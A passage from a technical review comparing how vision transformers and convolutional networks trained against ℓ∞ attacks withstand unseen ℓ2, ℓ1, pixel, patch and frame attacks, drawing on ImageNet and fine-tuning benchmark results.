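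The ℓ2 results are more reliable. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack in ℓ∞ lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points for each of the 20 networks on CIFAR-10. If a stronger ℓ2 attack had a similarly even effect, PVTv2 would keep most of its 18-point lead over ResNet in that norm. The gaps are larger among the networks retrained on Imagenette, where accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 60.55% for PVTv2, 21.27% for WideResNet and 18.45% for ResNet. Only a very uneven error could erase the 39-point difference between PVTv2 and WideResNet, though the ℓ2 radius in that test was 8, four times what most ImageNet studies use.

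## Released ImageNet models and the effect of the training recipe

ImageNet is better than CIFAR-10 or Imagenette for testing whether transformers withstand unseen attacks better than convolutional networks do. Several groups have released adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and Singh and colleagues attacked many of them with AutoAttack in all three norms. But the released networks were trained with different recipes, and for some architectures, changing the recipe affects robustness to unseen attacks as much as changing the architecture would.

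### Equal robustness to the trained attack

Early studies on ImageNet favoured transformers, but some compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) with ViT-B (about 86 million) and trained the two differently. Bai, Mei and colleagues considered this unfair in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights, and trained both for 100 epochs. With ordinary training, the two were almost equally accurate on clean images (76.9% and 76.8%).

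For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and a single-step attack, which saves computation. DeiT-S at first failed to learn, reaching only about 4% accuracy against five-step PGD. Its usual recipe includes heavy augmentation, and images that were both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard for it to learn from. When they increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%.

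At this stage DeiT-S scored 35.50% under AutoAttack, against 26.41% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then tried to give ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's recipe. Training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with heavy augmentation. But replacing ReLU, the nonlinear function between ResNet's layers, with GELU, the smoother function in DeiT, raised ResNet-50's score to 35.51%. They concluded that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks to such attacks.

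The two networks still used different recipes. ResNet-50 trained with stochastic gradient descent and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S trained with AdamW and three kinds of strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues gave DeiT-S the ResNet recipe instead, its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points and its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points. They matched the networks' size, training length and training attack, but let each keep an optimiser and augmentation that suited it. This seems a reasonable comparison, but any difference between the networks could come from the recipe.

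### The same networks under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks

The tie that Bai and colleagues found applies only to the norm used in training, ℓ∞. Singh and colleagues later attacked the same two released networks at the usual ImageNet radii (4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1). Under ℓ∞ attack, the networks' accuracy was again close, at 35.54% for ResNet-50 and 36.56% for the transformer (listed as ViT-S, since DeiT-S has the same architecture). The transformer was much more accurate under the other two attacks, with 41.40% against ResNet-50's 18.16% under ℓ2 and 21.82% against 3.90% under ℓ1.

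This is stronger evidence than the small-dataset results. A weak ℓ1 attack is a much less likely explanation, because Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack instead of plain PGD. Underfitting is also unlikely, because the two networks scored within about a point of each other both on clean images and under ℓ∞ attack.

Liu and colleagues had found a much smaller difference on ImageNet. They trained a ViT and a ResNet-101 with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and got these results:

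| Architecture | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 55.61 | 28.12 | 40.02 | 35.26 | 24.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.16 | 25.24 | 37.61 | 33.81 | 20.08 |

Liu and colleagues inferred from this pair that the transformer's advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. Their ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures aren't comparable with those of Singh and colleagues, because they come from plain PGD and the supplement that reports them gives no ℓ2 or ℓ1 radius for ImageNet.

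The two networks also seem poorly trained. Singh and colleagues tested a different released ResNet-101, which scored 69.52% on clean images, 41.02% under ℓ∞ attack and 6.56% under ℓ1 attack. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-101 scored 16 points lower under ℓ∞ attack, which it was trained to resist, yet its reported ℓ1 accuracy was five times as high. A weaker test, underfitting or both could explain this. The 18-point ℓ1 gap between Bai and colleagues' networks is better evidence about ImageNet, and shows no sign that the advantage disappears there.

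### One architecture under several recipes

If architecture determined how well robustness transfers, different groups' versions of the same network should have similar scores on unseen attacks. Singh and colleagues' comparison includes several sets of such versions, which come from their own work, from Bai and colleagues, from Salman and colleagues, from a recipe that Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal designed for transformers, and from the software toolkit EasyRobust. All the networks have their standard stems. "Steps" is the number of attack steps per training batch.

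| Architecture | Recipe | Epochs | Steps | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 100 | 3 | 65.88 | 33.18 | 18.88 | 3.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 67.44 | 35.54 | 18.16 | 3.90 |
| ViT-S | Bai and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 66.62 | 36.56 | 41.40 | 21.82 |
| ViT-S | EasyRobust | 90 | 3 | 65.9 | 39.24 | 32.18 | 10.54 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 300 | 2 | 69.22 | 44.04 | 37.52 | 15.12 |
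| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | 110 | 1 | 71.60 | 44.40 | 45.32 | 21.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 300 | 2 | 72.40 | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| ViT-B | EasyRobust | 90 | 3 | 70.42 | 43.02 | 47.26 | 27.08 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 50 | 2 | 73.32 | 50.02 | 52.14 | 33.12 |

The two ResNet-50s have almost identical accuracy under attacks in the unseen norms. Other ResNets in the comparison are similar, with the ResNet-101 scoring 6.56% under ℓ1 attack and a Wide-ResNet-50-2 scoring 4.48%. Adversarially trained ResNets seem to have consistently low ℓ1 accuracy, as most of them did on Imagenette.

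ViT-S varies much more. Its ℓ1 accuracy is 21.82% with one recipe and 10.54% with another, even though the second network is more robust under ℓ∞ attack. ConvNeXt-T shows the same trade-off. The recipe by Singh and colleagues raised its ℓ∞ accuracy by about four points over the earlier recipe but lowered its ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy by seven points each.

Different pairs of released networks support opposite conclusions about attention. Bai and colleagues' ViT-S beats Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T by seven points under ℓ1 attack, but Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T beats EasyRobust's ViT-S by eleven. The table lists only one recipe for both networks. With that recipe, they differ by 0.24 points under ℓ1 attack and half a point under ℓ2, though ConvNeXt-T is more robust under ℓ∞. ConvNeXt-T has no attention, so a lack of attention alone can't explain the ResNets' poor transfer.

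Training with a single attack step may give higher ℓ1 accuracy. Apart from ResNet-50, the small networks trained with one step have nearly the same ℓ1 accuracy: 21.82% for ViT-S, 21.76% for ConvNeXt-T and 22.72% for XCiT-S12, a transformer that also contains convolutions. The ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T models trained with two or three steps all score lower. Perhaps a weaker training attack leaves a network less specialised in the ℓ∞ norm. In one related experiment, Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with two steps of ordinary PGD instead of APGD. Its ℓ∞ accuracy was 1.1 points lower, but its ℓ2 accuracy was 1.0 points higher and its ℓ1 accuracy 1.6 points higher.

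Those differences are small, and the number of steps can't be the only factor. ViT-B improved in all three norms between the two recipes in the table, by about seven points in ℓ∞, five in ℓ2 and six in ℓ1. Swin-B, a large version of Swin, also improved in all three when another group trained it for 300 epochs instead of EasyRobust's 90, with three steps in both cases. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 18.04% to 23.91%. Better training for the ℓ∞ norm therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy in other norms. But the recipes differ in too many ways to tell from the table which part of a recipe matters.

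### Pretraining, augmentation and training length

Singh and colleagues also changed their recipe in three steps, keeping each change as they added the next. They started with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation.

The first change was clean pretraining, which means adversarial training started from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way instead of from random weights. Such a network has no robustness, but it already classifies clean images well, which helps early in a difficult optimisation. The second change was heavy augmentation, which randomly distorts images, blends pairs of images, pastes part of one image into another and erases rectangles. The third was training for 300 epochs instead of 50.

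The table shows the results for the versions with a patch stem.

| Architecture and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, random weights | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| + clean pretraining | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
| + heavy augmentation | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| + 300 epochs | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S, random weights | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
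| + clean pretraining | 66.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| + heavy augmentation | 65.2 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 16.2 |
| + 300 epochs | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |

Clean pretraining had the largest effect. It raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of both ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S. ConvNeXt-T also gained 13.5 points in ℓ2 accuracy and 10.1 in ℓ1, while ViT-S lost a little in both. Isotropic ConvNeXt, the convolutional network laid out like a ViT, gained more than ConvNeXt-T, with ℓ1 accuracy rising from 4.0% to 17.0%.

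Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 4.9 points in the trained norm but lowered it by about four in each unseen norm. It barely raised ViT-S's accuracy in the trained norm but improved it in the unseen norms. Longer training then raised ℓ∞ accuracy for both networks and left accuracy in the unseen norms about the same.

The ranking of ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T under ℓ1 attack changes over this sequence. ViT-S leads by six points when both start from random weights, ConvNeXt-T leads by six after clean pretraining, and they are level by the end. Over the whole sequence, ViT-S gained 12 points in ℓ∞, the trained norm, but none in ℓ1, so its norm overfitting got worse. ConvNeXt-T gained 11.5 points in ℓ∞ and 6.1 in ℓ1.

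On Imagenette, better training exposed severe norm overfitting in WideResNet. In these results, however, ConvNeXt-T's ℓ1 accuracy was lowest when the model was least well trained. Low clean accuracy can hide norm overfitting in one architecture and accompany poor transfer in another, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

The order of the changes probably matters. Heavy augmentation works here because the network has already learned from clean images. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a randomly initialized ConvNeXt, training failed. The effects also depend on the stem. Heavy augmentation lowered ConvNeXt-T's ℓ1 accuracy with the patch stem but raised it by 4.9 points with a convolutional stem. The published figures come from single runs, so differences of about a point may be chance, but the shifts of ten points or more are unlikely to be.

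Robust overfitting probably doesn't explain these patterns, because Singh and colleagues saved versions of each network during training and kept the one that was most robust on 4,000 images outside the test set.

A few other training settings were tested only under ℓ∞ attack. Starting from networks also trained on ImageNet-21k, a dataset about ten times as large, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less certain, had a similarly small effect. Reducing weight decay tenfold also had almost no effect, but increasing it tenfold cut the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 47.5% to 27.5%.

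### Larger networks

With the final recipe, the small ViT and ConvNeXt networks showed no difference in robustness to attacks in the unseen norms, but a difference appears at larger sizes. Every network in this table had clean pretraining and heavy augmentation.

| Architecture | Weights (millions) | Stem | Epochs | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | Patch | 50 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
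| ViT-S | 22.1 | Patch | 50 | 65.2 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 16.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.1 | Patch | 50 | 74.10 | 52.32 | 43.84 | 19.52 |
| ViT-M | 38.8 | Patch | 50 | 71.72 | 47.24 | 49.02 | 29.20 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | Patch | 50 | 75.62 | 54.34 | 48.52 | 23.70 |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | Patch | 50 | 73.32 | 50.02 | 52.14 | 33.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | Convolutional | 250 | 75.90 | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ViT-B | 87.1 | Convolutional | 250 | 76.30 | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |

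The last two rows are the best evidence in this comparison that ViT has an advantage over a modern convolutional network. ViT-B leads by 7.2 points under ℓ2 attack and 8.7 under ℓ1. Underfitting is not a plausible explanation, because ViT-B is slightly more accurate on clean images and only 1.5 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attack. Both networks have a convolutional stem and were trained for the same number of epochs with the same number of attack steps.

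It isn't clear why the advantage appears only at the larger sizes. Singh and colleagues started from ordinary networks that came from different sources, and the one for ViT-M had been trained with lighter augmentation than the others. The starting weights had large effects on the small networks, so they could account for some of the difference here too. Larger networks may also make better use of attention, but testing that would require the same pretraining at every size.

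ViT's advantage doesn't extend to every network with attention. The Swin-B trained for 300 epochs scored 56.16% under ℓ∞ attack, 47.86% under ℓ2 and 23.91% under ℓ1, very close to the scores of ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem. XCiT-L12, a larger version of XCiT-S12, scored 23.74% under ℓ1. Like ConvNeXt, Swin reduces resolution in stages and begins with small patches, so ViT's advantage could come from its constant resolution or large patches as well as its attention.

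The training recipe also matters at this size, and it affects robustness in the training norm as well as in unseen norms. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports an ℓ∞ accuracy of 28.81% for a ViT-B after ten epochs of adversarial training, and 34.62% with the paper's improved training method. Swin-B gained only 0.7 points from the same method, so the gap between the two architectures shrank from nine points to four. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a patch stem scored 50.02% at the same radius.

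### Web-scale training

Most public rankings of robust models don't show how well robustness transfers between kinds of perturbation. RobustBench, which tests published networks with AutoAttack, keeps a separate ranking for each kind it covers, so a network can top the ℓ∞ list regardless of its ℓ1 accuracy. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list at Ecosyste.ms, with entries up to 2024, the top network is a WideResNet with 73.71% robust accuracy. The highest-ranked vision transformer, an XCiT-L12, is 43rd with 57.58%.

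The families are much closer on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) name ConvNeXt and Swin as the two leading designs on RobustBench's ImageNet list at the time. The best earlier ℓ∞ results in their comparison were 59.6% for a Swin-L and 59.4% for a ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem. Their own plain ViTs reached about 70%.

The AdvXL method reduces the computation needed for adversarial training enough to train on more than a billion images. Most of the training uses images shrunk to 84×84 pixels and a two-step attack. Then come a much shorter stage at 224×224 pixels with a three-step attack and a very short one at 336×336. The images come from the web with captions instead of class labels. A separate, frozen language network converts each caption into a numerical representation, and the image network learns to match each image to its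 caption's representation.

The largest network, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attack, 70.4% under ℓ2 and 46.7% under ℓ1. A smaller ViT-H scored 69.8%, 69.8% and 46.0%. Both were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and no other ℓ∞-trained network in the comparison came within ten points of them in any norm. Wang and colleagues released the weights, and other researchers still use them. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL networks as the image encoders of multimodal language models.

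Some of the gain in the unseen norms may come from image size. Wang and colleagues list the same kind of ConvNeXt-L, trained at 224×224 pixels, with test images of two sizes:

| Test image size | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| 320×320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |

Larger test images added 9.2 points in ℓ2 and 11.6 in ℓ1, more than the difference between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The main reason is probably that the radii stayed the same. An ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker completely replace 25 pixels whatever the image size, which is about 0.05% of a 224×224 image but 0.024% of a 320×320 one. An ℓ2 radius of 2 allows a smaller average change per value when there are more values. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so larger images don't restrict the attacker further.

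There is no single correct way to adjust for this. Singh and colleagues suggest increasing the ℓ2 radius in proportion to the image's width, which keeps the average change per value constant. For a 336×336 image, the radius would be 3 instead of 2. With that adjustment, they found that larger test images improved ℓ2 accuracy only marginally. But the larger radius also lets the attacker change individual pixels more, which arguably makes the test harder.

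AdvXL's last training stage used 336×336 images. If the tests also used that size, its networks probably benefited from the same effect. Wang and colleagues measured their headline gains of 14.2 points in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1 against the ConvNeXt-L tested at 320×320, which is a fairer comparison than one with the 224×224 results.

Scale may also have improved robustness in general without making it transfer any better. ViT-g's ℓ1 accuracy is 66% of its ℓ∞ accuracy, the same proportion as for Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a patch stem, which was trained on ImageNet alone and tested at 224×224. This crude measure suggests that ViT-g improves on ViT-B by roughly the same proportion under all three norms.

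Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment with a convolutional network. Wang and colleagues compared ViT and ConvNeXt under their own method, but only against 20-step PGD in the ℓ∞ norm. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B, 54.2% to 52.5%. With larger versions of both networks and 400 million additional web images, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L, 62.2% to 58.5%. Size and data changed together, so either could have caused the reversal. Based on this result, they chose ViT for the largest runs, so the billion-image results have no convolutional counterpart in any norm.

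## Pretrained networks fine-tuned for robustness

Most specialised image classifiers start from a pretrained network, because few users have enough labelled images to train one from random weights. Users fine-tune this network, called the backbone, by replacing its final layer with one for the new classes and continuing to train it on their own images. Fine-tuning on adversarial images can teach the network the new task and make it robust at the same time.

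*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar et al., 2025) compared 40 backbones in this setting, and the best were mostly convolutional. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that convolutional networks overfit the ℓ∞ norm while transformers generalise, because the best convolutional networks in the comparison were ConvNeXts, not ResNets, and the rankings only partly measure robustness to unseen norms.

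### The benchmark

The benchmark classifies 18 of the backbones as attention-based, 16 as convolutional and six as hybrids. They have from about 5 million to 90 million weights each. The six datasets are small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. Five contain photographs of flowers, pets, cars, aircraft and assorted objects, and the sixth contains satellite images of land use.

Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned every backbone against ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 4/255, using both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. They applied each method under three protocols: training all the weights for 50 epochs, training all the weights for five epochs, and training only the new final layer for 50 epochs (linear probing). They tested each of the 1,440 resulting configurations on clean images, under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and on images with common corruptions such as noise,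 blur and snow, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

Heuillet and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each configuration, so the benchmark doesn't rely on a single recipe that suits one family better than another. They deliberately limited each search to 140 minutes of computation because users face the same constraint, but this limit allows fewer trials for slower networks.

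The attacks may have been weaker than standard AutoAttack. According to the appendix, the team cycled through the perturbation methods, applying one to each test image. For corruptions, this spreads 12 kinds over the test set. If they did the same with AutoAttack, each image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the full suite would give lower accuracies.

### How the scores work

A network's sum score is the total of its accuracies, each between 0 and 1, on five tests for each of six datasets. The maximum is 30.

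The Borda score, which comes from a voting method, uses only rankings. In each of the 30 tests, a network earns one point for every network ranked below it. Each protocol has 80 combinations of backbone and loss, so the maximum score is 30 × 79, or 2,370.

Two invented networks, tested on one dataset, illustrate both scores:

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Corruptions | Sum | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
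| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 2.85 | 3 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 2 |

Network A wins on both scores, although B is more accurate in both unseen norms and three times as accurate under ℓ1 attack.

The third measure, mean absolute correlation, describes a group of networks. For each dataset, Heuillet and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of tests across the group, then averaged the absolute values. If three networks score 60%, 50% and 40% under ℓ∞ attack and 6%, 5% and 4% under ℓ1 attack, their order is the same in both tests, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible value, even though each network is only a tenth as accurate under ℓ1 attack.

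### ConvNeXt and the other convolutional networks

Among networks with all weights fine-tuned for 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-B trained with TRADES came first. Its Borda score was 2,281 and its sum score was 19.79, an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 tests. Two versions of the hybrid CoAtNet-2 came second and third, with sum scores of 18.74 and 18.87. The best pure transformer was EVA-02, a later variant of ViT, which came sixth with a sum score of 17.60. The best network on each dataset was convolutional.

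However, ConvNeXt accounts for almost all of the convolutional group's success. All seven large convolutional backbones are versions of ConvNeXt-B, and no other convolutional design appears in the top 35. ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining came 64th and 65th out of 80.

Backbones also differ in their pretraining, which makes averages for each architecture family hard to interpret. The table compares sum scores for networks of similar size pretrained on the same labelled images, either ImageNet alone or the larger ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet.

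| Pretraining | Architecture | TRADES | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | 15.60 | 14.19 |
| ImageNet | CoAtNet-0 | 13.20 | 7.35 |
| ImageNet | Swin-T | 9.99 | 10.31 |
| ImageNet | ViT-S | 9.14 | 2.74 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 8.87 | 7.89 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 6.86 | 8.40 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Swin-B | 18.05 | 16.77 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 17.02 | 15.13 |
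| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ViT-B | 7.77 | 7.51 |

ConvNeXt-T scores well above the other smaller networks, but ResNet-50 scores about the same as the plain transformers. Among the larger networks, Swin-B has a higher sum score than ConvNeXt-B with either loss, and their Borda scores are almost equal. The widest gap in that group is between Swin-B and ViT-B, which both use attention.

An earlier study, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller gap in the same direction after fine-tuning all the weights of an adversarially pretrained ViT-B and Swin-B. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, Swin-B scored 54.13% under ℓ∞ PGD and ViT-B 44.15%. Both networks use attention, so attention alone doesn't predict how well a network will do after fine-tuning.

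ConvNeXt also accounts for the apparent benefit of TRADES to convolutional networks. Heuillet and colleagues concluded that convolutional and hybrid networks gain most from it. In their full ranking, switching from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES adds an average of about 460 Borda points for hybrids, 220 for convolutional networks and 210 for attention networks. The hybrids gained the most, though there are only six of them, and convolutional networks gained barely more than attention networks. All 11 ConvNeXts gained from TRADES, while the other five convolutional backbones, including both ResNet-50s, lost Borda points. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that TRADES curbs overfitting to local patterns, but any explanation based on convolution in general would have to explain why only the ConvNeXts gained among the convolutional networks.

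### Robustness to the unseen norms

Only 12 of the 30 tests use ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Another 12 measure clean accuracy and accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, the kind used in training, and six use corruptions. Clean accuracy correlated most strongly with accuracy on corrupted images and least strongly with accuracy under ℓ1 attack. A backbone that learns new tasks well can therefore score well on clean and corrupted images without resisting ℓ1 attacks.

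ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, may be such a backbone. *Battle of the Backbones*, a comparison of more than 1,500 training runs, found that convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets did best on most computer vision tasks. Robustness to corruptions is also a poor substitute for robustness to unseen changes in general. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), a ViT fine-tuned on some corruptions improved on new images with those corruptions, but not on other classes of corruption.

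The published rankings combine all five tests, and the separate ℓ1 and ℓ2 results appear only in the project's code repository. The rankings alone can't show whether convolutional networks as a group keep their lead in the unseen norms. They do limit how badly the winner, ConvNeXt-B, can have done, because its Borda score is only 89 points below the maximum. Even if it lost all 89 points under ℓ1 attack, its average rank in the six ℓ1 tests would be about 16th out of 80. Its average rank over the 12 ℓ1 and ℓ2 tests can't be worse than about eighth.

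On the object photographs and the satellite images, the best configurations were also accurate in absolute terms, at more than 80% in every test, including ℓ1 and ℓ2. The best network on each of these two easier datasets was convolutional, so at least some convolutional networks avoided severe norm overfitting there. This fits the ImageNet results, in which ConvNeXt withstood ℓ1 attacks much better than ResNet did.

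The mean absolute correlation is 0.740 for convolutional networks, 0.816 for attention networks and 0.871 for hybrids. Heuillet and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of more uniform robustness. The lower value for convolutional networks shows only that their order changes more from test to test, so it doesn't support the earlier finding that they generalise poorly between norms. A group in which every network collapsed under ℓ1 attack could have a correlation of 1, as in the invented example. The value also depends on which networks are in the group. The six hybrids range from very good to very bad, and large differences in overall quality tend to keep the order stable.

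### Networks that fail to learn the new task

Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with norms, because a network that can't classify clean images will do badly against attacks in any norm. ViT-S with ordinary adversarial training, for example, has a sum score of 2.74, or an average accuracy of 9% over tests that include clean images.

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of failure in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, a follow-up by an overlapping team. Networks without adversarial pretraining were slow to start learning the new task when fine-tuned with full-strength attacks from the first epoch. At an attack radius of 4/255, clean accuracy began to rise at around epoch 10 for the object photographs in Caltech256, epoch 25 for car models and after epoch 30 for aircraft. Final accuracy was lower when this rise began later.

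The remedy was to fine-tune on clean images for 12 epochs, then increase the radius steadily until epoch 37 and hold it at its maximum until epoch 50. The table gives results for Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models that is also in the larger benchmark. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ℓ∞ APGD attacks.

| Architecture | Clean, fixed radius | Robust, fixed radius | Clean, rising radius | Robust, rising radius |
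|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.6 | 43.2 | 88.9 | 57.7 |
| Swin-B | 60.2 | 29.7 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| ViT-B | 12.7 | 4.9 | 73.4 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 70.0 | 19.3 |

With a fixed radius, ViT-B and ResNet-50 barely learned to tell the cars apart. The rising radius removed most of the gap in clean accuracy between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, but the gap in robust accuracy stayed at about 38 points. Part of that gap may come from pretraining, since ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while ViT-B and ResNet-50 were pretrained only on ImageNet.

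Networks with the same pretraining data were closer in robust accuracy. With a rising radius, ConvNeXt-B led Swin-B by 2 to 14.5 points across five datasets. ViT-B and ResNet-50 were practically tied on two of the datasets, and ViT-B led by 2 to 7 points on the other three. Some of ConvNeXt's advantage in the trained norm therefore seems real, but these pairs show no general advantage for convolution.

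Heuillet and colleagues did not tune a schedule for the radius. If they kept the radius fixed, as is usual, slow learning could have lowered many of their scores, especially in the five-epoch protocol. The best sum score in that protocol was only 7.73, and the top four configurations all used adversarially pretrained backbones. Ngnawé and colleagues found that a fixed radius harms such backbones much less. On aircraft, for example, an adversarially pretrained ViT-B reached 63.0% clean accuracy, compared with 6.4% for a ViT-B with ordinary pretraining.

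The top eight configurations under linear probing, where only the final layer is trained, also used adversarial pretraining. The best was DeiT-S, a pure transformer, with a sum score of 9.13. The best ConvNeXt-T, also adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, scored 7.57. Hua and colleagues found that training only the final layer preserves much more of a backbone's existing robustness than training all the weights. The ranking of architectures under linear probing therefore probably depends more on the robustness they gained from ImageNet pretraining, while their ranking after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning probably depends more on how well they learn the new task.

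Neither Hua and colleagues nor Ngnawé and colleagues tested ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, so their results don't show whether the gains from better fine-tuning would carry over to unseen norms. They might not, since WideResNet overfit to the training norm on Imagenette under the improved recipe, which also raised the perturbation radius gradually.

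## Attacks outside the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms

Some attacks replace part of an image, as a sticker does, or move its pixels around, as a warp does, instead of adding a small perturbation to the whole image. ViT generalised better than ResNet to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, and transformers also have this advantage against some of these other attacks. The comparison depends heavily on whether the networks had adversarial training, because the best-known weakness of transformers, to small patches, comes from tests on networks without it.

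### Pixels, patches and frames after ℓ∞ training

Croce and Hein took seven ImageNet networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255 and attacked them in three ways that replace pixels completely. The pixel attack recolours any 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, chosen mainly by random search with up to 50,000 tries per image. The patch attack fills a 16×16 square, about 0.5% of the image. It optimises the patch briefly at each of 365 positions, then continues with the most promising fifth. The frame attack changes a border two pixels wide, about 3.5% of the image.

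The table gives percentages of 1,000 test images classified correctly. The modified ResNet-50 has a patch stem, depthwise convolution and the smoother GELU function.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | 100 pixels | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Bai and colleagues) | 68.2 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 36.7 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2 | 38.2 | 5.1 | 16.4 | 19.7 |
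| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and the first ResNet-50 to equal ℓ∞ robustness. DeiT-S leads by 19 points against the pixel attack, but only by seven against patches and six against frames. The pixel result is similar to the 18-point gap under ℓ1 attack, which is unsurprising because an ℓ1 attacker can also make large changes to a few pixels.

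DeiT-S's lead against frames mostly disappears when the ResNet-50 is trained differently. Croce and Hein retrained a ResNet-50 with two attack steps instead of one, starting from a network already trained on clean images. It matched the first ResNet-50's ℓ∞ accuracy, but its accuracy against frames was 4.6 points higher, which left it 1.5 points below DeiT-S. With 1,000 images, that remaining gap could be chance. The new recipe barely helped against the pixel attack, so the ResNet's weakness there looks more like a property of the architecture.

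ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, is about as robust as DeiT-S to patches and is the least robust network to frames. Against the pixel attack, it is more robust than the ResNets but less robust than the two networks with attention. It is more than ten points ahead of DeiT-S under ℓ∞ attack, so it loses a larger share of its robustness than DeiT-S does when the attack changes. Among these networks, those with attention are more robust to scattered pixel changes, but this pattern does not hold for patches or frames.

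### Patch attacks aimed at attention

Transformers might be expected to do worse against patches because attention connects distant positions, so a patch in one corner can immediately affect the processing of the whole image. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) worked out how an attacker could use this.

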